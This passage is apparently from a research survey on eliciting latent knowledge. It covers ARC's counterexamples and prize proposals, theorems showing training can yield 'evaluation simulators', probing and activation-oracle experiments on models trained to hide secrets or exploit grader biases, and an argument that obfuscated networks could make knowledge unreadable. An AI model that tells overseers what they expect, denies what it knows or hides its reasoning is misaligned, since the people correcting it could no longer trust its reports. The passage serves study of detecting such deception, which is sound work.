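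Another approach is to penalize the reporter for each of the predictor's intermediate results it uses, with larger penalties for later results. When the screen tears after the thief has left, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while the human simulator has to wait for the predicted footage to learn whether the owner will notice. But the penalty may fail with a careful thief who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. After he rigs the camera, he may or may not steal the diamond, but the owner will certainly never believe he did. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show that either the diamond is safe or the owner will believe it is safe can answer "safe" at that point. If this shortcut ever lowers the penalty during training, training may produce a reporter that uses it.

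A person could test a reporter's honesty by comparing its answers across cases. Suppose two break-ins are nearly identical, except that the fake screen tears in one of them. A reporter that announces a theft only where the screen tears looks suspicious, even though each answer seems reasonable alone. The human simulator treats every case separately, so nothing keeps its answers consistent with each other. If the developer picks the cases to compare at random, a dishonest reporter would have to stay consistent across an enormous number of possible comparisons, and honesty might be the easiest way to pass.

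The counterexample is a reporter whose answers are chosen to look consistent under the checks people can apply. It might not need the full predictor for this. Suppose the human picture of the world has $N$ variables and the predictor's has $10^{12}N$. The reporter could run an intermediate model with $2N$ variables many times, find the patterns that would make a person suspicious and adjust its answers to hide them, using less computation than translating from the predictor would take. It is doubtful that such a small model would catch most of these patterns. Christiano and colleagues call their argument far from watertight and think some consistency check might give the direct translator a large computational advantage.

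### The 2022 prize

In early 2022 ARC invited other people to play the builder. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that the proposal got past every counterexample ARC had already listed, not that it solved ELK. ARC then described a new difficulty for each family of winning proposals. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered. That is some evidence that the problem is hard, although ARC was the judge and assessed the proposals only on paper.

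Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter be continuous, meaning that its answers should change only slightly when the predictor's internal state changes slightly. In a series of thefts, the fake screen might go up in one second, then half a second, and so on, until it goes up between two frames of the camera. The diamond is gone every time, so the direct translator's answer hardly changes. The human simulator reports the first nine thefts, when the camera catches the screen going up, and then abruptly reports that all is well. A penalty on abrupt changes would count against the human simulator if similar situations always had similar internal states. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, and adding the word "not" to a sentence greatly changes its meaning while barely changing the internal state.

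The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, because honest answers should contain useful information. But a reporter could also encode information in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Another group of entries tried to recognise a human simulator by its resemblance to a model of human behaviour. This fails if training produces a simulator so obfuscated that nobody can recognise its workings.

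Some winners proposed training a reporter first for a very simple predictor, where direct translation is probably the easiest way to answer, and then updating the reporter in small steps as the predictor improves. Each small update should be easier than switching to a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center links this to a common view among machine learning researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest because staying honest takes only small changes.

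ARC's counterexample uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A predictor could track each cell, or it could track "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid. Suppose it starts with cells and then mixes in predictions based on gliders, at first with very little weight. The predictor changes smoothly, but the direct translator suddenly needs a new set of definitions. Adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier. The resulting reporter would be honest about facts the predictor stores as cells but would imitate people about facts it stores as gliders. Any attempt to keep a reporter honest by following the predictor through training has to deal with such jumps.

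### Training on labelled evaluators

Other entrants proposed training a model on judgements from a series of increasingly careful overseers, each labelled with its place in the series. They would then ask the model for the judgement of an overseer more careful than any in the data. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model may learn only how the data for each label were generated, in which case nothing ensures that it behaves well on a label the training process could never have produced.

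*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes two small experiments on a similar idea. In one, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and wrongly accepting it earned $s$, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and represented how easily the evaluator could be swayed. If those values are evenly spread, both choices earn the same average reward, so a model without information about $s$ has little incentive to reject wrong answers. Models trained without that information accepted 47.9% of wrong answers, about the same as before training. Other models were trained with a description of the evaluator alongside each problem. When the description was of a completely strict evaluator, which had never appeared in training, they accepted 21.6%. The result was unstable, because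 three of the nine runs did not show this improvement.

In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for an "unbiased" answer. The model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels and 82.0% for the original model before it was trained on slanted answers.

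So a model can sometimes extrapolate to a better evaluator than any it trained under. In both experiments, though, people already understood the better standard, and anyone can check a one-digit sum. ARC's objection concerns facts that even the best evaluator in the series would miss.

### Honesty and truthfulness

The 2021 counterexamples each defeat a particular method, while Friedl and colleagues looked for a result that covers many methods at once. They use causal influence diagrams, which add variables for the agent's decisions and its reward to the causal diagrams described earlier. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can see when it decides, and an arrow into the reward shows what the reward depends on. In their weather example, an agent reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the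 agent can make a good guess about it. But the developers have no record of sunshine, so no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward.

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the agent's own best guess. Write $Y$ for the fact in question, $o$ for what the agent observes and $\Pr_A$ for the agent's own probabilities. The answer $y$ is honest if

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every alternative } y'$$

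A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest but false call. Another referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, ignores their accurate report and disallows a good goal. That call is also honest and false, but this referee had all the information needed to get it right.

Friedl and colleagues prove that the gap between correct and honest answers disappears for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer, because its best guesses are then always correct. So it is reasonable to reward true answers when developers can check them. If a referee earns a bonus for each call that an infallible video review confirms, they do best by reporting their best guess.

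Economists have long known how to reward people for revealing private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. But the winner of an auction actually receives the object, whereas a reporter in use may receive nothing for a true answer. Its training therefore has to produce a disposition to answer honestly even when no reward follows.

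### The impossibility theorems

For the theorems, the diagram also includes an evaluator, which examines the evidence and reaches a verdict. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that always predicts the verdict. This generalizes the human simulator to evaluators that need not be human.

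In the main example, an engineer judges whether pieces of code are correct, and an agent learns from those judgments. The table lists some cases, on the assumption that the agent can always find any fault in the code.

| Code | Truth | Engineer's verdict and simulator's answer | Honest answer | Reward for honesty | Reward for simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: works | correct | correct | correct | 1 | 1 |
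| Training: obvious fault | faulty | faulty | faulty | 1 | 1 |
| Training: fault the engineer always misses | faulty | correct | faulty | 0 | 1 |
| In use: subtle fault | faulty | correct | faulty | none | none |

Theorem 5.1 covers training that includes the third row. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible on the training reward is dishonest. Occasional random mistakes don't have this effect. Suppose the engineer approves code with a certain kind of fault 10% of the time, unpredictably. Answering "faulty" then earns an average reward of 0.9 and answering "correct" earns 0.1, so the honest answer is the better policy. If the engineer approves such code 70% of the time, the averages are 0.3 and 0.7, and the best policy is to call the faulty code correct. The proof assumes only that the agent is optimal in training, so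 it shows how the agent responds to this kind of fault but not what it says about code unlike any in the training set.

Theorem 5.2 covers the case without the third row, where the engineer never makes a mistake in training. The proof compares two goals, "say what is true" and "say what the engineer will conclude", which lead to the same answers on all the training code. An agent that always pursues the second goal therefore gets full marks in training, so a training method that could produce any agent with full marks could produce this one. When this agent finds a subtle fault that the engineer would miss, it still answers "correct". Training with perfect feedback can therefore produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes outside training.

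### How much the theorems show

Theorem 5.2 depends mainly on the assumption that training is indifferent between the two agents, by which Friedl and colleagues mean that, for all the developers know, the training method may produce either one. Given that assumption, the conclusion follows in a few lines. The theorem also does not give a probability for the bad outcome. It applies equally to a method that produces an evaluation simulator once in a million runs and to one that produces it every time.

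The paper's abstract describes the result as covering every training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour, but the formal theorem is narrower. A learning algorithm that uses only data about behaviour can still favour some solutions over others, and the theorem would not apply if developers knew that their algorithm favoured honest ones.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. This rules out a mismatch between their concepts, which Christiano and colleagues tentatively count among ELK's key difficulties, though they are very unsure how much of the problem it accounts for. The assumption makes the negative result somewhat stronger, because honesty is not guaranteed even when every question has a clear meaning for the agent. But a method that met the conditions for honesty in this setting could still fail on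 a predictor with unfamiliar concepts.

Training favours some solutions over others even when they earn the same reward. Harris and colleagues summarise evidence that gradient descent tends to fit simpler functions first. They also discuss experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the errors in them. The strong model recovered the right answers more reliably if it had first trained on related material without labels, which suggests that it could correct the errors because it already had the relevant concept. If "true" is a simpler concept for a model than "what this labeller would say", training may well produce an honest reporter.

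This is a good reason to doubt that the human simulator is inevitable, but the tendency is towards simplicity, which favors honesty only when honesty is the simpler option. The strong models also copied some of their teachers' errors. Models do learn sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which is a simple rule that earns a high reward when raters like agreement. That fits Theorem 5.1, which concerns such predictable mistakes.

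A broader objection is that a worst-case standard rejects methods for failures that may never happen. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline might simply work and that language models may think mostly in human concepts. They also acknowledge that developers might be able to rely on weaker systems, whose tasks people can break into parts they understand, until those systems help find something better.

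Their reply is about what developers could know in advance. The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every question that people can check, so a good record on such questions does not show which of the two a developer has. An experimenter can learn more by training a reporter on a weak labeller's judgements and testing it on answers that only the experimenter knows. A reporter that passes is not just imitating the weak labeller, but it could be imitating someone as well informed as the experimenter. Passing with today's models is also weak evidence about larger ones if direct translation becomes harder as predictors grow.

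The counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but not that it is likely to. They are therefore weak as forecasts, but much stronger against a claim that a method is guaranteed to work. A developer deciding whether to use an imperfect method needs to know how often it fails, and neither the builder–breaker game nor the theorems provide that number. The penalties on complexity and time might make human simulators rarer in practice, even though each penalty fails in some imaginable case.

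The theorems do not rule out methods that give developers good reason to expect the honest agent. More varied training data can exclude agents that imitate a poorly informed evaluator, although Theorem 5.2 applies again wherever the better-informed evaluator would also go wrong. Developers can also look at how an agent reaches its answers. In the code example, the honest agent works out whether the program fails, while the evaluation simulator works out whether the engineer would notice. The two agents give identical answers in training but compute them differently. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to supply feedback that depends on this difference.

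## What can be read out of a finished model today

The simplest tool for reading a finished model is a linear probe. It multiplies each of the model's activations (the numbers that make up its internal state) by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total means "true". A developer can train these weights on statements that people have labelled. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. On a collection of ten datasets, CCS did better than asking the model directly. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" models to give wrong answers. *Split Personality Training* cites their finding that probes could still recover the right answers from these models. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a less encouraging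 2023 study by Farquhar and colleagues, in which CCS labelled statements by whether a character in the prompt agreed with them.

CCS gives the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It subtracts the average activations for each ending, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

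$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 50% to everything. A pair of 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025, compared with 0.25 for a pair of 0.5s. But nothing in the loss refers to truth. Suppose a character, Alice, gives her opinion in every prompt. Changing the answer from "Yes" to "No" also flips whether it matches Alice's opinion, so a probe that tracks Alice's opinion can reach as low a loss as one that tracks the truth.

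### Labels that a model gives itself

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, applied a similar principle to training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, let a pretrained model label a dataset and then fine-tuned it on its own labels. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for labels that obey simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to the same sum cannot both be correct. It also prefers labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. If $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ its label and $D_{-i}$ all the other labelled examples, this second part of the score is

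$$\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i})$$

Finding the best set of labels exactly would take too much computation, so the algorithm labels examples one at a time and uses the change in the score to decide whether to keep each new label.

Wen and colleagues tried this on Meta's Llama 3 models, using tasks such as checking maths solutions, recognising common misconceptions and judging which of two replies was more helpful. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked as well as fine-tuning on the datasets' own labels, and better than fine-tuning on labels from crowd workers. The misconceptions result is the most relevant to ELK, because a model that merely repeated popular opinion would do badly on that task.

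The method finds only concepts that are already "salient" to the model. Wen and colleagues give the example of someone's personal preference for poems about the sun, which the algorithm cannot discover. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains in theoretical terms that ICM and related methods favour the set of behaviours to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability, and that they succeed when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that generated the data. But a model trained on human writing can also predict well what people believe, and labels based on those beliefs could be just as coherent.

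Canavan and colleagues tested methods of this kind on examples where something other than truth stands out. They included CCS, several other probes, and a method that uses less compute than ICM and had produced labels of similar accuracy, but they did not run ICM itself. In one test, a model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. In another test, each statement had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual accuracy.

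An overseer looking for rare attacks will also have to work with examples that are almost all harmless. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on sequences of computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe. They then measured the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5, and none of the unsupervised methods exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion weights but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

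They also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed right answer. The methods gave scores nearly as confident for the value judgements as for the maths. An overseer using such a method could not tell whether the model knows the answer to a question or has no answer to it.

### Models trained to keep a secret

*Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* provides a more direct test, using models that had each learned to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One family gave hints about a secret word, another answered in ways that suited a user of a particular gender, and a third followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. To confirm that each model had learned its secret, the experimenters first gave it a task that it could do well only by using that fact. A smaller language model then acted as auditor and had to guess the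 secret.

Techniques that use only text worked best. When the auditor's questions asked for the secret directly, the best of these techniques exposed it more than 90% of the time in the gender and encoded-instruction families. Every technique mostly failed on the secret-word family. Information from the activations also helped the auditor, though less. As a control, the experimenters took the same readings from the original models, before the secret training, and these were generally no help except with some of the encoded instructions, which the original model could already decode.

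The activations revealed less partly because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret. The activations may then contain no trace of it, so an investigator has to read them while the model is using the secret. The SmartVault's predictor is an easier target in this respect, because it has to infer the theft to predict the footage.

The way experimenters plant a secret can also make it too easy to find. In an earlier version of the experiment, the training data for the secret-word models contained no unrelated conversation. The secret affected the models' activations so widely that the internal readings worked unrealistically well. The final version added at least ten times as much ordinary chat.

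### Decoders that describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, much like the reporter in ELK. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built each oracle from a copy of the model under study and fed the activations into the copy's internal state. They used about a million training examples, which included questions about instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks where the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

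Karvonen and colleagues also tried the oracles on the secret-keeping models, although no oracle had been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. With a single question, an oracle recovered the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. For the encoded instruction, the rates were 59% and 52%. They also fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and gave each model only a person's name. Oracles for the openly available models named facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. Limitations in the target models may partly explain these low scores. The target models answered open questions about the invented people with over 80% accuracy but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same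 questions.

An oracle may answer correctly by reconstructing the nearby text from the activations or from its own prior knowledge, so a correct answer does not prove that it read anything deeper. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested for the first possibility. They had a model work on complete puzzles and on versions with a key fact missing. They then copied neutral phrases from its reasoning on the complete puzzles into its reasoning on the incomplete ones, so that the same words appeared whether or not the fact was missing. The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

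The second possibility came up in their work on Chinese models that give false answers about politically censored topics. These models are unusual test cases because the experimenters did not plant the secret. But the oracle came from the same model family and already knew the facts, and it did at least as well without the activations as with them.

Oracles have improved somewhat since then. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained them on questions about what a model would write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but the oracles still often made things up. Bauer and colleagues also argue that the earlier oracles were better at detecting sycophancy than they had seemed. Those oracles tended to answer "No" to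 everything, which lowers accuracy but may leave the ranking of cases intact. In Bauer and colleagues' test, an oracle with 50% accuracy had an AUROC, which measures ranking, of 0.83. This does not explain Jakkli and colleagues' earlier result, because they had already used AUROC and found 0.60 at best.

Asking an oracle the same question several times helps filter out bad answers. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers about the secret word and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, though only 19.4% of cases remained. But an oracle can be consistently wrong. In an arithmetic test by Jakkli and colleagues, the oracle kept giving "10" and "12" for problems whose answers ranged from −8,369 to 2,408. A check for agreement might have accepted these answers.

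All of these oracles learn from questions whose answers the developers know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training two models together. One describes an activation $h$ in words, and the other tries to reconstruct $h$ from the description alone. Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and its reconstruction, which rewards descriptions that contain the information the second model needs. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations, but the descriptions contained many false details about the text, at a rate that stayed roughly constant through training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes or recurred in the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

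### An honest persona inside the model

Split Personality Training gives a model a built-in reviewer, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on after the model has answered. Its main test used a Llama model that had learned to exploit invented biases in its graders, such as a preference for irrelevant population figures, and to deny doing so. The reviewer's training data contained none of these biases. Half of the test answers showed one of them.

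| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without the persona | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Original Llama, never trained on the biases | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Best persona, with its extra weights also active while it rereads the answer | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Best persona that reads the unaltered activations | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

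The original Llama caught nearly half of the biased answers from the text alone, so the persona's advantage is smaller than its raw score suggests. The highest score comes from a version whose extra weights change the activations as it rereads the answer, so it is weaker evidence than the 87.3% in the last row that the persona can read the internal state that produced the answer. In both versions, the persona runs on weights that contain the biases, so it could have recalled them without reading them from the activations. The experimenters trained each version only once and reported results for the best of two to four wordings of the reviewer's instructions.

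Still, some of the written reviews named the particular bias the model had exploited, which an outside reader could not have known. This is good evidence that the persona drew on something the model had learned.

### Scoring facts that nobody knows

In nearly all of these experiments, the experimenters had planted the fact or could look it up, so they could calculate a success rate. ELK matters most for facts that no overseer knows. An overseer who reads "the diamond is gone" from the SmartVault's predictor has no known answer to check it against.

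Researchers often use the known answers to build a method as well as to score it. CCS does not determine which end of its scale means "true", so Canavan and colleagues chose the direction that scored better. They also took the activations from the part of the network where CCS had worked best on unmodified maths problems. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for the oracle in each test and chose between them using a separate set of examples with known answers. These uses are modest, but an investigator with no known answers would have to carry over such choices from another task and hope that they still worked.

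*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 84.7% at recovering latent knowledge, although the six scores in its main table average 83.4%. The first two stages of its method find and verify the relevant features by checking which ones make the correct answer more likely, so an investigator has to supply that answer first. At most, the method could show that a model contains an answer somebody already has.

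A human simulator would also score high on known facts, since people know those facts too. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could therefore fail without anyone noticing until the failure caused serious harm.

An experimenter can sometimes check a reading of a model's belief without knowing the right answer, by changing things that should affect the belief and seeing whether the reading changes as predicted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, which they accept nobody can observe directly. They compared test conversations with real ones, made test scenarios more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. The descriptions of its activations changed as predicted each time, even in conversations where the model hardly ever mentioned a test. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary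 coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. The comparison with real conversations is the weakest of these checks, because a decoder might detect that a text looks like a test whether or not the model had.

In another experiment, a system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations, turned the edited description back into activations and fed the difference into the model. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which suggests that the description had captured something it was using.

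A stronger test would use facts that nobody knows yet but that somebody can measure later. Suppose a model has learned from raw laboratory data to predict how 200 new compounds behave. One team reads from the model's internal state whether each compound damages ozone, and seals its answers before another team measures the compounds. If chemists' best guesses turn out to be right for 160 of them, a readout that merely imitates chemists will score 80% but get all of the other 40 wrong, so the experimenters should look at those 40. They would also have to check the model's other predictions to see whether it had relied on the right answer for those compounds, since no method can recover a fact the model never learned. They should also run the decoder without any activations, as Jakkli and colleagues did.

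This would only partly solve the problem, because a readout that predicted what chemists would conclude from their measurements would also pass. It would differ from an honest readout only where the measurements were misleading, as when the thief puts a picture in front of the SmartVault's camera.

There are reasons to expect useful results before anyone solves this. Developers have not built today's models to hide what they know, so the models' activations may be far easier to read than in the worst case that cryptography suggests. Even when models were trained to deny a fact, a smaller auditor recovered it in most runs in two of the three families. But these secrets were simple and came from a single round of fine-tuning. The experimenters expect that secrets learned in longer, more varied training may be more spread out and harder to find.

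Partial recovery can also be valuable when people can check what it suggests. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations kept mentioning a user whose first language was really Russian, so the researchers searched the training data. They found prompts that somebody had translated into English without translating the answers, a problem nobody had planted for an experiment.

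The usefulness of such leads depends on how hard they are to check. Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful and that a reviewer performs as well as the best persona in the table. Out of 1,000 answers, it will flag about 48, of which about one will be harmful. An overseer who can check answers then has far fewer to check. One who cannot could still reject all 48, but would lose about 47 harmless answers.

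## The cryptographic argument against extracting knowledge from a finished model

The probes and decoders described so far work on models that nobody set out to make unreadable. Cryptographers study programs built so that anyone can run and inspect them, but nobody can recover a particular fact from them in a reasonable time. If a neural network could be such a program, no method of reading finished models would work on all of them.

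A password checker is a small example. A hash function turns an input into a string of fixed length. It is quick to compute, and nobody knows a practical way to run a good one backwards. Suppose somebody picks a secret string $s$ of 128 random bits, computes its hash $h = H(s)$, writes $h$ into a program and destroys every other record of $s$. Given a 128-bit input $x$, the program computes

$$P_{\text{hash}}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } H(x) = h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

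The program accepts $s$ and, almost certainly, no other string. (If $h$ is 256 bits long, the chance that another 128-bit string shares it is about 1 in $10^{38}$.) A reader who has the whole program can see $h$, but the best known way to find $s$ is to try the $2^{128}$ (about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$) possible strings one by one. A computer that tested a billion billion strings a second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all.

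### Recognising a string and knowing it

Although $h$ completely determines $s$, the program can only check whether an input is $s$. It cannot print $s$, and no step of its computation contains $s$ until a user types it in. The program can therefore recognise $s$ without knowing what it is, just as a model that cannot break a cipher does not know the encrypted message. Failing to extract $s$ is not a failure of ELK, which only requires a model to report what it knows. An overseer who wants to know whether a given input is $s$ can run the program.

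A second program stores $s$ itself and compares each input with it:

$$P_{\text{plain}}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x = s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This program contains $s$ and uses it on every run, and anyone who reads the code can copy $s$ out. The two programs give the same output on every input, so they differ only in how they compute it.

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) give an example in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*. Alice discovers a faster way to factor large numbers and wants to sell Bob a program that uses it for some narrower task, without teaching him how to factor. If she succeeds, Bob will be in the same position as an overseer with an unreadable model, because his program will rely on knowledge he cannot extract from it.

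### Two definitions of obfuscation

The argument against extraction uses a definition called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It applies to Boolean circuits, which are programs built from AND, OR and NOT gates. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, require an efficient, randomised algorithm $i\mathcal{O}$ with two properties. The rewritten circuit must give the same output as the original on every input. And for any two circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ that have the same size and the same behaviour, no efficient algorithm $D$ may be able to tell which of them the obfuscator started from:

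$$\big|\Pr[D(i\mathcal{O}(C_0)) = 1] - \Pr[D(i\mathcal{O}(C_1)) = 1]\big| \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a security setting, and raising it gives more protection but makes the program slower. "Efficient" means that the running time of $D$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $\lambda$. For every constant $c$, the bound $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is smaller than $1/\lambda^c$ once $\lambda$ is large enough.

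The guarantee compares two programs and does not specify what the obfuscator hides. If a program were the only one of its length with its behaviour, an obfuscator could leave it unchanged and still satisfy the definition.

A stronger definition, the "virtual black box", requires that an efficient reader can learn nothing from the obfuscated program that they couldn't work out by running it on inputs of their choice, without seeing the code. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their proof uses the fact that one program can be the input to another. In simplified form, the first program returns a secret $\beta$ when it receives a secret $\alpha$, and zeros otherwise. The second takes a program as its input and returns 1 if that program turns $\alpha$ into $\beta$. Anyone who holds both programs, however scrambled, can feed the first to the second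 and get a 1. Someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs would have to guess the secrets, and will almost certainly see only zeros.

Barak and colleagues then combined the two programs into one. They also built programs whose full source code anyone can reconstruct from any other program that behaves the same way. They called the counterexample somewhat contrived and proposed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out.

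In an informal account of its research, the Alignment Research Center says that iO prevents an efficient observer from learning anything about the original algorithm except its input-output behaviour. Taken literally, this is much closer to virtual black-box obfuscation, which is impossible in general. The argument against extraction needs only the weaker definition of iO, but relying on that definition also weakens the conclusion.

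### What follows for an extractor

Let $C_0$ be the program that stores $s$ and $C_1$ the program that stores only its hash, with idle gates added to the shorter one until they are equally long. Assume that no other string has the same hash, so that they behave identically. Now suppose somebody has an efficient extractor $E$ that reads an obfuscated program and finds the secret string. By the definition of iO,

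$$\Pr[E(i\mathcal{O}(C_0)) = s] \approx \Pr[E(i\mathcal{O}(C_1)) = s]$$

If these probabilities differed noticeably, anyone could tell the two obfuscated programs apart by running $E$ and checking whether its output hashes to $h$. Anyone with $h$ can write and obfuscate $C_1$ without knowing $s$. An extractor that found $s$ in the obfuscated $C_0$ would therefore also reverse the hash. If the hash is secure, no such extractor exists, even though $C_0$ contained $s$ explicitly before obfuscation.

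The same reasoning applies to other facts. If an efficient extractor works on the obfuscated version of a program, it also works on any equally long program with the same behaviour, once that program has been obfuscated. The extractor can therefore find only what is recoverable from every such program, including the least informative one.

That can still be a lot, because an obfuscator must preserve behaviour. In the SmartVault example, an owner with an obfuscated predictor could run it on a variation of the plan in which the false screen tears, and see an empty pedestal in the predicted footage. But the owner might lose access to the intermediate result, the predictor's probability that the diamond is gone.

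Even this depends on a second program of the same length in which the secret is hard to find. For the password, the hash provides one. For the diamond, somebody would need to show that an equally long predictor could forecast exactly the same footage while storing the diamond's location in a form that nobody can read efficiently. Nobody has done this for a realistic predictor. If every accurate predictor of that length revealed the location to an efficient reader, obfuscating one of them would not necessarily hide it.

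It is also debatable whether the obfuscated program still knows $s$. Defining a system's knowledge as only what some quick procedure could extract from it would make everything a model knows extractable, but it would not make anyone safer. An obfuscated SmartVault would still choose the same plans as before, including the thefts, and its owner could no longer find out why.

### Whether such obfuscators exist

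According to Jain and colleagues, every earlier construction of iO needed assumptions invented for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of those assumptions. Their own construction uses four assumptions that people had already studied for other reasons. Two concern systems of linear equations with errors, one in which every equation is slightly off and one in which a few are badly wrong. The third concerns a type of algebraic group that cryptographers use for encryption. The fourth is that a very simple generator, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits, can produce numbers that look random.

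Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) reduced the list to three assumptions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) then replaced the assumption about generators with one about a second version of the problem in which a few equations are badly wrong.

A large quantum computer could break these constructions by solving the group problem. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) defines iO with a quantum distinguisher and lists four candidates that might satisfy the definition. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, are more cautious and call the existence of quantum-resistant iO the field's main open question. They note that all current candidates based on lattices, the usual source of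 quantum-resistant cryptography, need non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be false. They show that, given a standard assumption about noisy equations, obfuscating one special class of functions would be enough to achieve quantum-resistant iO. Hsieh, Jain and Lin, in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, report that cryptanalysts found structural weaknesses in recent assumptions of this kind, and propose another assumption.

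The argument is therefore reasonably well founded against an overseer with ordinary computers, but it assumes that these problems are hard, and nobody has proved that any of them is. None of the constructions is practical for a program the size of a large network.

### An obfuscated reporter

Boolean circuits can compute essentially anything a neural network can. A developer could in principle convert a network into a circuit, obfuscate the circuit, and convert the result back into a larger network. So some set of weights would implement the obfuscated program, whether or not training would ever find those weights.

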